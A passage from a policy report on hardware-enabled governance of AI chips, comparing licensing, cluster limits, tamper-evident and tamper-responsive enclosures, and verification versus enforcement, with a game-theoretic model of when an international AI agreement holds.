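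Petrie identifies several harder problems. Designers would have to fit the blocks into a complicated layout, and auditors would have to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoided them. A flaw in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. The manufacturer would also have to cooperate, and a new design would take years to replace the chips already in use.

Renewals also require data to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with one 128-bit number each would produce 160 kilobytes per chip. The operator of an isolated data centre might worry that the supposedly random numbers contained secrets. Firmware licences that rely on recorded licence numbers avoid this problem because the licences can enter through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

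Petrie would mix several types of block on each chip so that one flaw could not unlock all of them. One type uses no cryptography. The authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits. For each licence, the block picks 50 of these bits at random, and the licence must state their values. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess around 25 of the 50. That would take about 34 million attempts, or roughly a year if the block imposed a one-second wait between guesses.

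As designed, the blocks either allow all work or stop the chip. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future research.

### Limiting which chips can work together

Another approach lets each chip run but limits how many can work together on one job. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* classes this approach and offline licensing as "rule enforcement", and metering and location checks as "effective oversight".

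RAND's version, the "fixed set", limits chips to slow connections with everything outside an approved group, or pod, like the groups Scher and Thiergart suggested. Ansari describes a proposal, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that NVLink carries on an H100. FlexHEG's encrypted clusters could enforce a similar limit. Whoever approved the groups would decide how large a cluster could be, but would not need to keep renewing permission.

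A fixed set depends on the assumption that chips in a large training run must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Low-communication training methods weaken this assumption. Typically, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the groups combine their changes. Ansari's April 2026 survey reports that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, the groups combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

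By a rough calculation, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would hinder such a run very little. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes to a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes. Sending it every 38 minutes requires an average of about 9 megabytes per second, less than a hundredth of the limit. On the same schedule, a trillion-parameter model would need about 0.9 gigabytes per second, just within the limit. Combining changes from many groups would require more traffic, while compression would reduce it.

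The calculation doesn't show that a trillion-parameter model would learn well with so few exchanges. The largest run in Ansari's survey was far smaller, and a source Ansari cites considered it unclear whether low-communication training could keep up with the frontier. Rahman is more confident that it could. Ansari also quotes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which called the long-term usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable" because training could already be done with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

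A lower limit would be harder to evade but would interfere with more scientific computing. Ansari found no quantitative study of where to set it. Pod size might matter more than bandwidth. If each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, small pods restrict the model's size no matter how rarely the groups communicate.

### Compulsory updates and conditional licences

Some designs use enforcement to support verification. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if it missed one. This would keep the processor's security fixes and rules up to date.

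A device that enforces rules needs compulsory updates, because its owner could otherwise avoid a new rule by never installing it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose licences that specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor would block the chip if its firmware was too old or if it had operated for too long without a new licence. Updates can be optional for a device used only for verification, because its signed claims can include the version of the checks it used, and a verifier can reject claims from an old version.

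This report counts compulsory updates as enforcement, even if the firmware only records and signs, because whoever signs the updates can stop the chip by withholding them and could add restrictions to a later version. For owners who want protection against this, Petrie and colleagues favour devices that only verify claims, perhaps with binding commitments, and have no mechanism for forced updates.

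Renewing a licence can also depend on evidence of compliance. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licensing firmware with signed records from a TEE, which auditors would check before an authority renewed the licence. Suppose licences last a month and the rule prohibits training runs above 10^25 FLOP. At the end of each month, the developer sends the auditors signed records of its work. The authority issues the next licence if the records show that the developer followed the rule; otherwise, the chips stop when the current licence expires.

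The chip then has the much simpler task of verifying a signature and tracking its allowance, while people or more powerful computers judge the records. An authority could enforce rules too complicated for a chip to check. It might also be able to use existing hardware, but it would have to accept that hardware's physical weaknesses.

The disadvantage is that the chip does not block the prohibited run itself, so a developer could break the rule early in the month and continue until the licence expired. An honest developer's chips could also stop working if records were missing or ambiguous. Compute accounting often leaves some work unexplained, so the authority would have to decide how much unexplained work justified refusing a licence.

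Similarly, under the strictest version of the verification certificates discussed earlier, the person who confirms receipt of a chip's certificates may not judge their contents, but can still restrict the chip by withholding confirmation.

### What exists and what is only a design

Several commercial products already restrict what a processor or its user can do, but their makers did not design them to enforce limits on AI training.

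| Mechanism | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud customer's account | Widely used |
| Intel On Demand, which controls access to processor features | Commercial product |
| Nvidia's restrictions on cryptocurrency mining | Introduced in 2021 |
| Offline licensing for AI chips, including RAND's 1 per cent fallback | Design only |
| Embedded off-switches | Design only |
| Fixed sets enforced by the chips | Design only; limits on a cluster's external connections are closer to use |
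| FlexHEG rules, commitments, licences and baselines | Design only; an early prototype measures power |
| Compulsory updates and licences conditional on evidence | Proposals that build on existing secure boot and attestation |

Intel's product is the commercial product most similar to offline licensing, and Ansari reports that RAND made the same comparison. Nvidia's mining restrictions are closer to refusing a particular workload, because the chip had to distinguish mining from other uses. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler because it doesn't require the chip to make that distinction. Both examples are good evidence that manufacturers can build processors that limit their own use, but much weaker evidence that such limits would withstand a government with its own chip laboratories and thousands of processors to experiment on.

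## How much physical protection does each layer need?

An owner has the chips in its own building and can study them in private for years, so every mechanism described so far needs some physical protection. How much depends on whether the owner fears being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to hide it, from overt adversaries, who break them openly and accept the consequences.

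Tamper-evident protection, which leaves signs of interference for an inspector, can deter a covert adversary. It does little against an overt one, because the inspector would learn only what the owner has already made public. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how an owner has used its chips. Guaranteeing how a chip will be used in the future requires a tamper-responsive device, which disables the chip before the owner can remove the restrictions on its use.

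Cankaya describes the covert case with a simple inequality, based on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from cheating, a detection chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough to deter it, so even an imperfect seal is useful. An overt adversary has already accepted the consequences of exposure, so a higher chance of detection won't deter it. Protection against that adversary has to make the attack fail or cost more than working chips are worth.

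The two kinds of adversary also differ in how many people they can use. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats on domestic rules to tell only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens. They think a state might use hundreds of specialists for a covert attack and thousands for an open one.

### What each layer has to protect

Observation mainly requires protecting the measuring instrument. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of power monitoring, assumes that the verifier has a meter outside the chip whose readings nobody can forge. The owner controls everything else, including the chip's clock speed and number formats. Seals and inspections would have to prevent anyone from forging the readings. This should be easier than protecting a whole accelerator, and an owner who tampers with the meter gains nothing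 unless the verifier still trusts its readings.

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret, because a thief could use it to sign false reports. If inspectors checked a chip's seal once a year and found it broken, they would have to doubt up to a year of reports. A device used only for verification may therefore still need to erase its keys when someone opens it. For devices that hold secrets, Petrie and Aarne also suggest a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a verifier can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

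Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as they can with records. If an owner had altered 1,000 out of 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked 300 would very probably find at least one, provided they recognised the signs of tampering. They would probably miss ten altered chips, but so few make little difference to a limit on frontier training. Even a few altered chips matter much more if someone wants to steal a model's weights, because one compromised device may be enough.

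Verification can use several independent kinds of evidence. An owner would have to falsify them all consistently, which makes verification less vulnerable than any single instrument or key.

Enforcement is harder to protect than verification because an owner can benefit from an attack even if everyone knows about it. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips leaves a treaty and stops receiving licences. If it can remove the licence check, it still has 100,000 working chips, even if broken seals reveal the tampering. Erasing the signing keys may not help either, since a chip can train a model without signing anything. The response to tampering has to leave the chip unusable, whether the chip enforces licences or binding commitments.

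Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute protection. Evasion should cost companies and other private groups more than compliance, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence. This argument is convincing for verification but incomplete for licences and off-switches, which Ansari's survey also covers. For those mechanisms, it depends on Ansari's claim that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time.

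Petrie and Aarne are less sure about that. They say the cost per chip is hard to estimate and would depend on the equipment available, the time each chip took and how often attempts succeeded. An H100 costs about $30,000, so a state that could free its chips for a few thousand dollars each would have good reason to do it.

### How a device can reveal or respond to tampering

The simplest protections come from nuclear monitoring, where inspectors put seals on equipment and leave cameras running. Data centres usually have cameras already, but the owner controls them. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne proposes extending existing attestation to a whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access. Some Cold War seals have apparently proved breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult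 to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) makes a secret key out of small physical differences between objects. No two enclosures are exactly alike. If a fine conductive mesh runs through an enclosure's walls, a circuit can measure the mesh's electrical properties and calculate a key from them. Damage to the walls changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key the device needs to sign reports and decrypt its data.

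A PUF needs no battery, because any damage from tampering is still there when the power returns. However, calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that calculate the key at startup, then use the same circuit to monitor the mesh and delete the key if anything disturbs it.

Continuous monitoring of this kind can respond in milliseconds. The sensors may measure the resistance or capacitance of the mesh, or send radio waves through the enclosure and check how they reflect. Unlike a PUF, the sensors need power at all times, including while the chip is in transit, so the enclosure needs a battery or another backup power source. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response, to avoid a single point of failure.

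How a device should respond to tampering depends on what it is protecting. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys, which protects confidential data and stops the device from making credible claims. Erasing the keys can also stop a chip from working if it needs a key to decrypt its firmware. But many chips share the same firmware, so a single leaked copy could weaken the protection for all of them.

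Permanent disablement is more reliable because it breaks circuits that the chip needs, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Designers could build some methods into new chips and add others to existing ones. A 2025 conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported bench tests that destroyed an older Nvidia GPU, but left licensing and safe handling to future work.

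Petrie and Aarne warn that if chips can destroy themselves, a state might hide a backdoor in the system and use a signal or a timer to sabotage other countries' accelerators. They would keep the enclosure separate from the guarantee processor, partly to simplify the design and partly so that different parties could make the two components.

Companies have some experience with such enclosures. In April 2025, only four devices had the highest of the four security levels in FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. All four came from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Their makers publish little about the designs, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise the best enclosures available. Verification can tolerate such an attack if it is slow or leaves traces,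 but enforcement needs a better enclosure.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Existing enclosures mostly protect small processors that do cryptography. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and its enclosure would have to let that heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker.

The barrier could go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, or it could enclose both. Air cooling would then require openings in the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any line of sight. With liquid cooling, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

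An enclosure could surround a chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, and one with standard rack dimensions could go into many data centres. But larger enclosures have more surface to defend, and a single breach exposes everything inside.

They also need more repairs, and ideally nobody would open an enclosure after closing it. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Many such problems need no physical repair. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance per year of a fault that does:

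| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance that at least one needs repair within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 (a server) | 34% |
| 72 (a rack) | 98% |

The operator could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. At the same failure rate, a rack of 72 would lose about ten in three years. Leaving failed chips in place is easier with Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than with Google's chips. Those form a grid, so one failure disrupts the routes between others. Alternatively, technicians could open the enclosure under supervision, following a procedure that prevents anyone from using a repair to disguise tampering.

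O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could disrupt training even if each chip rarely raises one. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 100 years would mean 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. If each alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the loss would be $30 million a year, or 1 per cent of what the chips cost. Over three years, the loss would reach 3 per cent, which is more than the 1 to 2 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical cases, but less than the 5 per cent they would allow for a regulatory requirement.

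A false alarm does much less harm if it only prompts an inspection. Too many false alarms would still weaken deterrence. Cankaya points out that a cheater could then dismiss real evidence as a malfunction.

### Software, firmware or new hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips. The quickest depend on whatever physical protection the chips already have.

| Change | Whose help it needs | Physical protection | Most suitable use |
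|---|---|---|---|
| Software, checked through a TEE | The owner | That of existing processors | Verification under domestic regulation |
| Firmware update | The manufacturer of the component, which must sign the code | That of existing chips, though signals inside a chip are harder to alter | Verification, or licences against weaker adversaries |
| Retrofitted processor and enclosure | The data centre operator, and probably the chip designer | A new enclosure, but the added parts are easier to separate from the chip | Verification between states |
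| Integrated hardware | The chip designer | Protection inside the chip, with a larger enclosure around it if needed | Enforcement, and the strongest verification |

Software alone is a weak basis for an agreement between rivals. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that doesn't rely on secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne see TEE-based software as a stopgap for international use, and would strengthen it with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat.

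A retrofit could cover chips that owners already have, including those in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest models. But someone has to add it after manufacture, so the parties would need to make sure no chips disappeared before then. Integrated hardware makes diversion harder because the guarantee processor is part of the chip from the start, but it can't protect chips already in use.

Integrated hardware is also the slowest option, at 3.7 to 7.9 years by the estimate given earlier. That includes one to four years for design, which is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing older chips. The replacement time is based on Epoch AI's data, in which the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use at the start would provide about a tenth of the total after 2.7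 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years, even if owners kept them all running. If growth were slower, older chips would make up a significant share of the total for longer.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate counts from when the manufacturer begins serious work. If that had happened in April 2025, when they published the estimate, the new chips would have replaced older ones in frontier development between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If work started in January 2027, this would happen between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

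Integrated hardware could not have met the FlexHEG target of large-scale deployment by 2027. The target depended on firmware or retrofits, which Petrie and Aarne thought could be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. They estimated 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods, and 12 to 44 person-years to study and design a guarantee processor. An enclosure that could withstand an overt attack by a state might need a separate project, perhaps led by a government with access to classified research.

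Retrofits now look unlikely to meet the 2027 target either, since FlexHEG had no working prototype when Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026. Related work was also at an early stage. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also from April 2026, reported that TEEs and similar technologies already provided some governance functions, but that full governance built into the chip was unavailable for most hardware. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, offered a plan for a prototype.

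Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is the closest commercial product, but its encrypted links do not replace a tamper-responsive enclosure. A tamper-evident retrofit for verification could probably be ready several years before hardware that can enforce rules against a hostile state.

### Can rival states trust the same chip?

An enclosure protects a chip after it leaves the factory, but not against anything the designer or manufacturer has hidden inside the chip. That risk is especially serious for the guarantee processor, because both sides would rely on its signatures.

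Petrie and Aarne think the open, auditable processor described earlier could earn that trust. Because it would sit beside the AI chip, it could also check confidential data locally and, if the parties wanted enforcement, block the chip. They acknowledge that a state might use its role in the design to introduce subtle weaknesses, which may be very difficult to rule out.

Cankaya, in the June 2026 draft on network taps, urges researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. The main difficulty is proving that a chip contains nothing harmful, because some changes made during manufacture are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The flaws described in the survey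 also cannot be patched once the chip is in use.

The record of nuclear arms control is another reason for doubt. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Securing a supply chain well enough to satisfy even one government takes years, but Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months.

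In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own processors and uses them to check the other side's. For example, the prover recalculates the network tap's hashes. The only shared parts are simple optical components, which either side can take to a laboratory to inspect. If the equipment needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly so that neither can choose the result.

The same approach can use a powerful chip that the verifier doesn't trust. When the verifier wants to repeat a large AI model's calculation, a small device it trusts gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer. The chip then has to do the calculation because it can't copy the answer, and the small device compares the results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also avoids the need for hardware that both sides trust. The prover could repeat the calculation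 inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

The two positions overlap, since FlexHEG could also use processors from several manufacturers and compare their results. But FlexHEG would compare them inside a closed device, while Cankaya would let each side check the results with its own equipment. For a verification agreement in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case, because the design avoids an unsolved problem and relies mostly on existing parts.

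Verification still needs guards and cameras, and Cankaya doubts that tamper-proof hardware will replace them soon, if ever. If the chips' owner expelled the guards, the other side would know at once that something was wrong, but the chips would keep running. Stopping the chips would require an attached device that the owner could not remove, and the owner would have to accept it before any dispute began.

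## Why keep verification separate from enforcement?

An owner gives up more by accepting a chip that somebody else can stop than by agreeing to report what the chip has done. FlexHEG illustrates this choice. Its first version, in August 2024, depended on enforcement. A version eight months later made enforcement optional and explained why.

### The original FlexHEG vision

The FlexHEG concept came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist also known as davidad. Dalrymple (2025) defined it in *flexHEG*, a talk published that February, using three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation. The owner of a FlexHEG device would keep confidentiality and integrity, whatever later updates contained. A governing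 authority would control availability, and could block a computation even if a foreign government was secretly helping the owner.

The authority would have to publish its policies, except for confidential material such as test questions, and would have no hidden way to shut down one company's service. It might update the policies every ten minutes so that it could respond to an emergency. It could also permanently give up a power through an update that rules out certain future policies. Chips could receive the policies and updates by satellite broadcast and never send anything back.

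Dalrymple's examples went well beyond limits on training. In one, a chip would require a tradable digital token, similar to a taxi medallion, before running an advanced AI agent. If only 50,000 tokens existed, no more than 50,000 such agents could run worldwide.

In this vision, enforcement makes privacy possible. If every chip reliably blocks forbidden work, no authority needs to know who owns it, where it is or what it is running. With verification, the owner keeps control of the chip but gives up some privacy by disclosing information about its use.

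### Why enforcement became optional

Dalrymple also co-wrote the April 2025 report with Petrie and two others, and in it they explained why early devices probably could not work this way.

Part of the problem is that a chip cannot tell what a computation is for. For example, a customer who asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer system could be the system's owner or a criminal. A chip also cannot apply a standard as vague as "safe". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a rule could instead require developers to use a certain amount of compute to supervise each model in use. A device could measure the amount of compute, but not whether the supervision was any good.

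An investigator can ask who the customer is, read the contract and judge the explanation. But once a decision depends on these checks, someone outside the chip has to receive information, so the original promise of complete privacy can't be kept.

The original vision also needed almost flawless rule-checking software, update procedures and physical protection, since nobody would be monitoring the chips. Petrie and colleagues thought nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it was widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need to know where the devices were, which would require the registry that the plan in the 2024 memo was meant to avoid.

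Permanently limiting future policies would also be difficult. To forbid any update that makes chips report to an authority, designers would need a formal definition of "reporting" that covered every disguised version of it, and they would have to put that definition in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they managed this, the governments in charge might choose not to restrict themselves.

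Finally, states might see internationally imposed rules inside their chips as violating their sovereignty. This is a judgement about how governments would react and isn't based on negotiations, but the later dispute over alleged kill switches in American chips suggests that the concern is real.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that the verification-only devices described earlier, without forced updates, would come closest to the spirit of the original. They did not reject enforcement, and some of their arguments count against it more than others. Defining the rule is a serious problem for a ban on malicious use but much less so for a cap on training compute, which can be specified exactly in code. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips would block the training of a few especially dangerous kinds of model, while states would share verified test results for other powerful models.

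### What a mistake would cost

Any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. If a guarantee processor wrongly blocks a training run on 100,000 chips and the problem takes a day to resolve, the developer loses 2.4 million chip-hours. If the processor only reports the suspected breach, the run continues while people investigate.

An investigation may also force the developer to reveal confidential work to clear its name. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer could instead build a harmless job that sets off the same false alarm. This would show that the check was faulty without exposing the original job.

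Checks can also miss real breaches, and blocking makes it easier for an owner to find out which ones. The owner sees immediately whether a job is blocked, so one who doesn't mind being caught can keep changing a forbidden job until it runs. A verifier can keep the details of its check private, at least for a while, and later run an improved version on old records, so an owner who evades the first check may still be caught. Petrie and Aarne warn that it would be hard to keep a check secret from a state, and some agreements would require the method to be public. An enforcing device could also keep records, but re-examining them can only expose a breach, not prevent it.

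Aarne and Petrie are most worried about a flaw that would let one state quickly remove the restrictions on all its own chips. If that state could also veto changes to the rules, it could keep every other state's chips restricted. With verification alone, the other states would still have unrestricted chips and could respond as soon as they discovered the breach.

### Who gains power over the chips?

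Petrie and colleagues argue that devices used only for verification would give states no coercive power they did not already have. Owners would know what they were proving and could refuse to prove it. Enforcement gives whoever controls the rules an easy way to affect every chip at once. Even a rule that applies to everyone can be used to harm one country. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly in that country. A government that issues licences for individual devices could target a single company.

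Verification can also start on a small scale. A developer or a state could publish a verified test result without a treaty, and if others followed, the practice might grow into a formal agreement. If FlexHEG devices were scarce, states could use them only to test finished models. Enforcement on a small number of chips achieves much less, because anyone willing to break the rules openly can move the work to other chips.

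### What enforcement can do that verification cannot

The original case for enforcement begins with irreversible harm. According to the 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, penalties after an AI catastrophe could be pointless. In their interim report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues added that a violation might make the violator too powerful for anyone to punish. If either claim is right, learning about a breach afterwards is not enough, however good the evidence.

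Enforcement can also work against people who don't fear punishment. A terrorist group that obtains smuggled chips has no reason to send anyone a truthful report. But chips that block large training runs will still block them after being smuggled, as long as their physical protection holds. The group could look for unrestricted chips instead, so this benefit depends on how many remain in circulation.

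Aarne and Petrie call a related difficulty the "missing chips problem". A government could report that 5,000 chips had disappeared in transit and then use them in a secret data centre. Since some chips really do go missing, other governments could not be sure that it was lying. If the chips needed licences to run, the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licences of the missing chips, which would then stop working.

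Rules enforced on the chip also make an agreement harder to leave. A party to a verification agreement can abandon it overnight and use all its chips for forbidden purposes. If the chips enforce a shared set of rules, no state can change those rules alone. States that manufacture AI chips could still leave by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time and give the others some warning. Weaker states might value this arrangement because they would no longer have to rely on a stronger state's promises.

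Enforcement has only a limited privacy advantage over verification. A chip that can decide by itself whether a job breaks a rule can also sign a statement that no job has broken it, without giving any details. The verifier would then learn only who the owner was and that the owner had complied. Early enforcing devices might also reveal the owner's identity, since they too would need inspections and a registry. Enforcement would have a clearer privacy advantage if devices became secure enough to need no inspections.

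Aarne and Petrie say that verification would also generally rely on the threat of some punishment for a breach outside the chip, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. If nobody is willing to carry out the threat, accurate evidence may change little. They add that the actors most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to such pressure.

The case for enforcement is therefore strongest against thieves and small groups, and for limits that are easy to define. It is weaker between major powers because if one abandons the agreement, the others can retaliate by doing the same.

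### A model of when an agreement would hold

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether the threat of retaliation would be enough. In the game, two states or blocs have agreed to restrict AI development. Each can keep to the agreement or defect, for instance by secretly training a prohibited model. When the other side finds out, it defects too, and an unrestricted race begins. The race ends either with one winner or in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI systems.

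The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each state of an agreement that both keep. The model sets it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected payoffs after a defection are:

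First to defect: U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

Other state: U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D))

Defecting doesn't pay if the first of these is less than 1, the value of keeping the agreement. This means that the agreement is stable when:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))]

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The limit is then 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. A state would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning before defection became attractive. The payoffs for two possible chances of winning show the difference:

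| What happens | Payoff to state A | Payoff to state B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| A defects first, with a 60% chance of winning | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| A defects first, with an 80% chance of winning | 1.08 | 0.27 |

Verification affects P(W|D), A's chance of winning if it commits a breach. If B discovers the breach quickly, A has little time to build a lead, so that chance stays close to 50 per cent.

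If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, defecting is not worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Under the inequality, this threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), or one third in the example. Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their formula. Their main text also calls 1.5 the minimum value of winning, but it must be the maximum for the result to hold.

The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the number because their model covers a world without coordination and includes lesser catastrophes. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would value winning at close to 1, while one that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth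 equally would value it at between 2 and 10.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance of success is enough to make defection attractive. If it is worth more than about 2.2, defection is attractive even at 50 per cent, so the agreement would fail no matter how quickly the other side detected a breach. In this model, verification can stabilise the agreement only if governments are fairly satisfied with what they have or see the race as very dangerous.

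The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which makes defection look riskier than it may be. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. For simplicity, the model assumes that the agreement benefits both sides equally and that any detected breach ends it. In practice, a state might respond to a minor violation by demanding more inspections.

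The same payoffs show why false suspicion is dangerous. If whoever defects first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a state gets 0.81 by defecting first but only 0.54 if its rival does. By this calculation, a state that thought its rival had more than about a 41 per cent chance of defecting would do better to defect first, even if it would rather keep the agreement. Verification can help by showing each side that the other is complying, as well as by catching cheats.

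An agreement works only if both sides are willing to sign it, and the state that is ahead has less reason to do so. If that state has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, joining makes sense only if that state estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leading state.

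They conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than an enforcement agreement, as long as verification could address the risks that led to the agreement. If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond immediately because its chips are unrestricted, whereas under enforcement it may need a long time to free its chips after the first side defeats the restrictions. If, for illustration, the first defector had a 55 per cent chance of winning under verification and an 85 per cent chance under enforcement, defection would be worth 0.74 and 1.15 respectively, using the values in the main example.

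This comparison leaves out how likely a state is to find a way around the restrictions. If enforcement made that very unlikely, the larger reward might not matter. A verification agreement could also collapse more dangerously, because both sides would have large numbers of chips ready for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforcement would be more stable if a few hours of rule-breaking could give one side a decisive advantage, though in April 2025 they did not find this very plausible. Their model is a good reason to doubt that enforcement always makes an agreement more stable, but it does not show that verification is better.

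### Could verification hardware become control hardware?

Verification and enforcement rely on many of the same components. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware is meant to stop users from installing apps from outside Apple's store. It suggests that similar security features could verify how people use AI chips. Conversely, a system built for verification could later restrict what people do.

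How easily a verification device could become an enforcement device depends on where it sits. A current probe around a power cable cannot block a computation, and no software update will change that. But all the chip's data and instructions pass through an interlock, which Petrie and Aarne describe as able to monitor the flow, control it or do both. New firmware might therefore be enough to make an interlock that only records data start blocking it. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. If it sits on the data path, a fault or sabotage could stop the AI chip even if nobody had written a rule to block anything.

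Owners already face some of this risk, because a firmware update might add the licence checks described earlier to existing accelerators. An owner could refuse the update, but would miss any security fixes included in it. If the owner installed it, rollback protection could prevent them from returning to a version without restrictions.

A proposal described as verification may also include enforcement. IFP presents its programme as hardware-based verification, but also says the technology could maintain "fine-grained guarantees about how these chips can be used". A chip owner might reasonably ask whether this means recording past use or limiting future use.

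### Is compelled attestation already coercive?

The law may require a chip's owner to provide evidence even when the device lets them refuse. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments might compel owners to verify their chip use, but that in almost all cases the device itself would not. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that FlexHEG could make some reporting requirements easier to impose. A regulator that now asks for one compute total might ask for a signed record of every large job once such records take almost no effort to produce. Verification can therefore add to coercive power by making existing powers more effective, even though it gives nobody direct control over a chip.

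The difference matters when a chip owner refuses to provide evidence. Suppose an exporting country responds by no longer selling chips to a state that refuses. If the state has no other supplier and would otherwise have kept pace with the 2.3-fold annual growth in Nvidia computing power cited earlier, after one year it will have about 43 per cent of the computing power it would have had, and after two years about 19 per cent. The pressure is severe, but the state's existing chips keep working while it negotiates or looks for another supplier. If those chips needed short-term licences to run, they could all stop within days.

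Attestation can also support restrictions enforced by other people's machines. Aarne and Petrie describe devices that would not share advanced models with any device that couldn't prove it had recent firmware. An owner could decline the new firmware and keep using the chip, but would lose access to those models. The licences described earlier that depend on evidence of compliance go further and combine verification with enforcement, because an owner who sends no evidence eventually loses the use of the chip.

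### What would make the limit credible?
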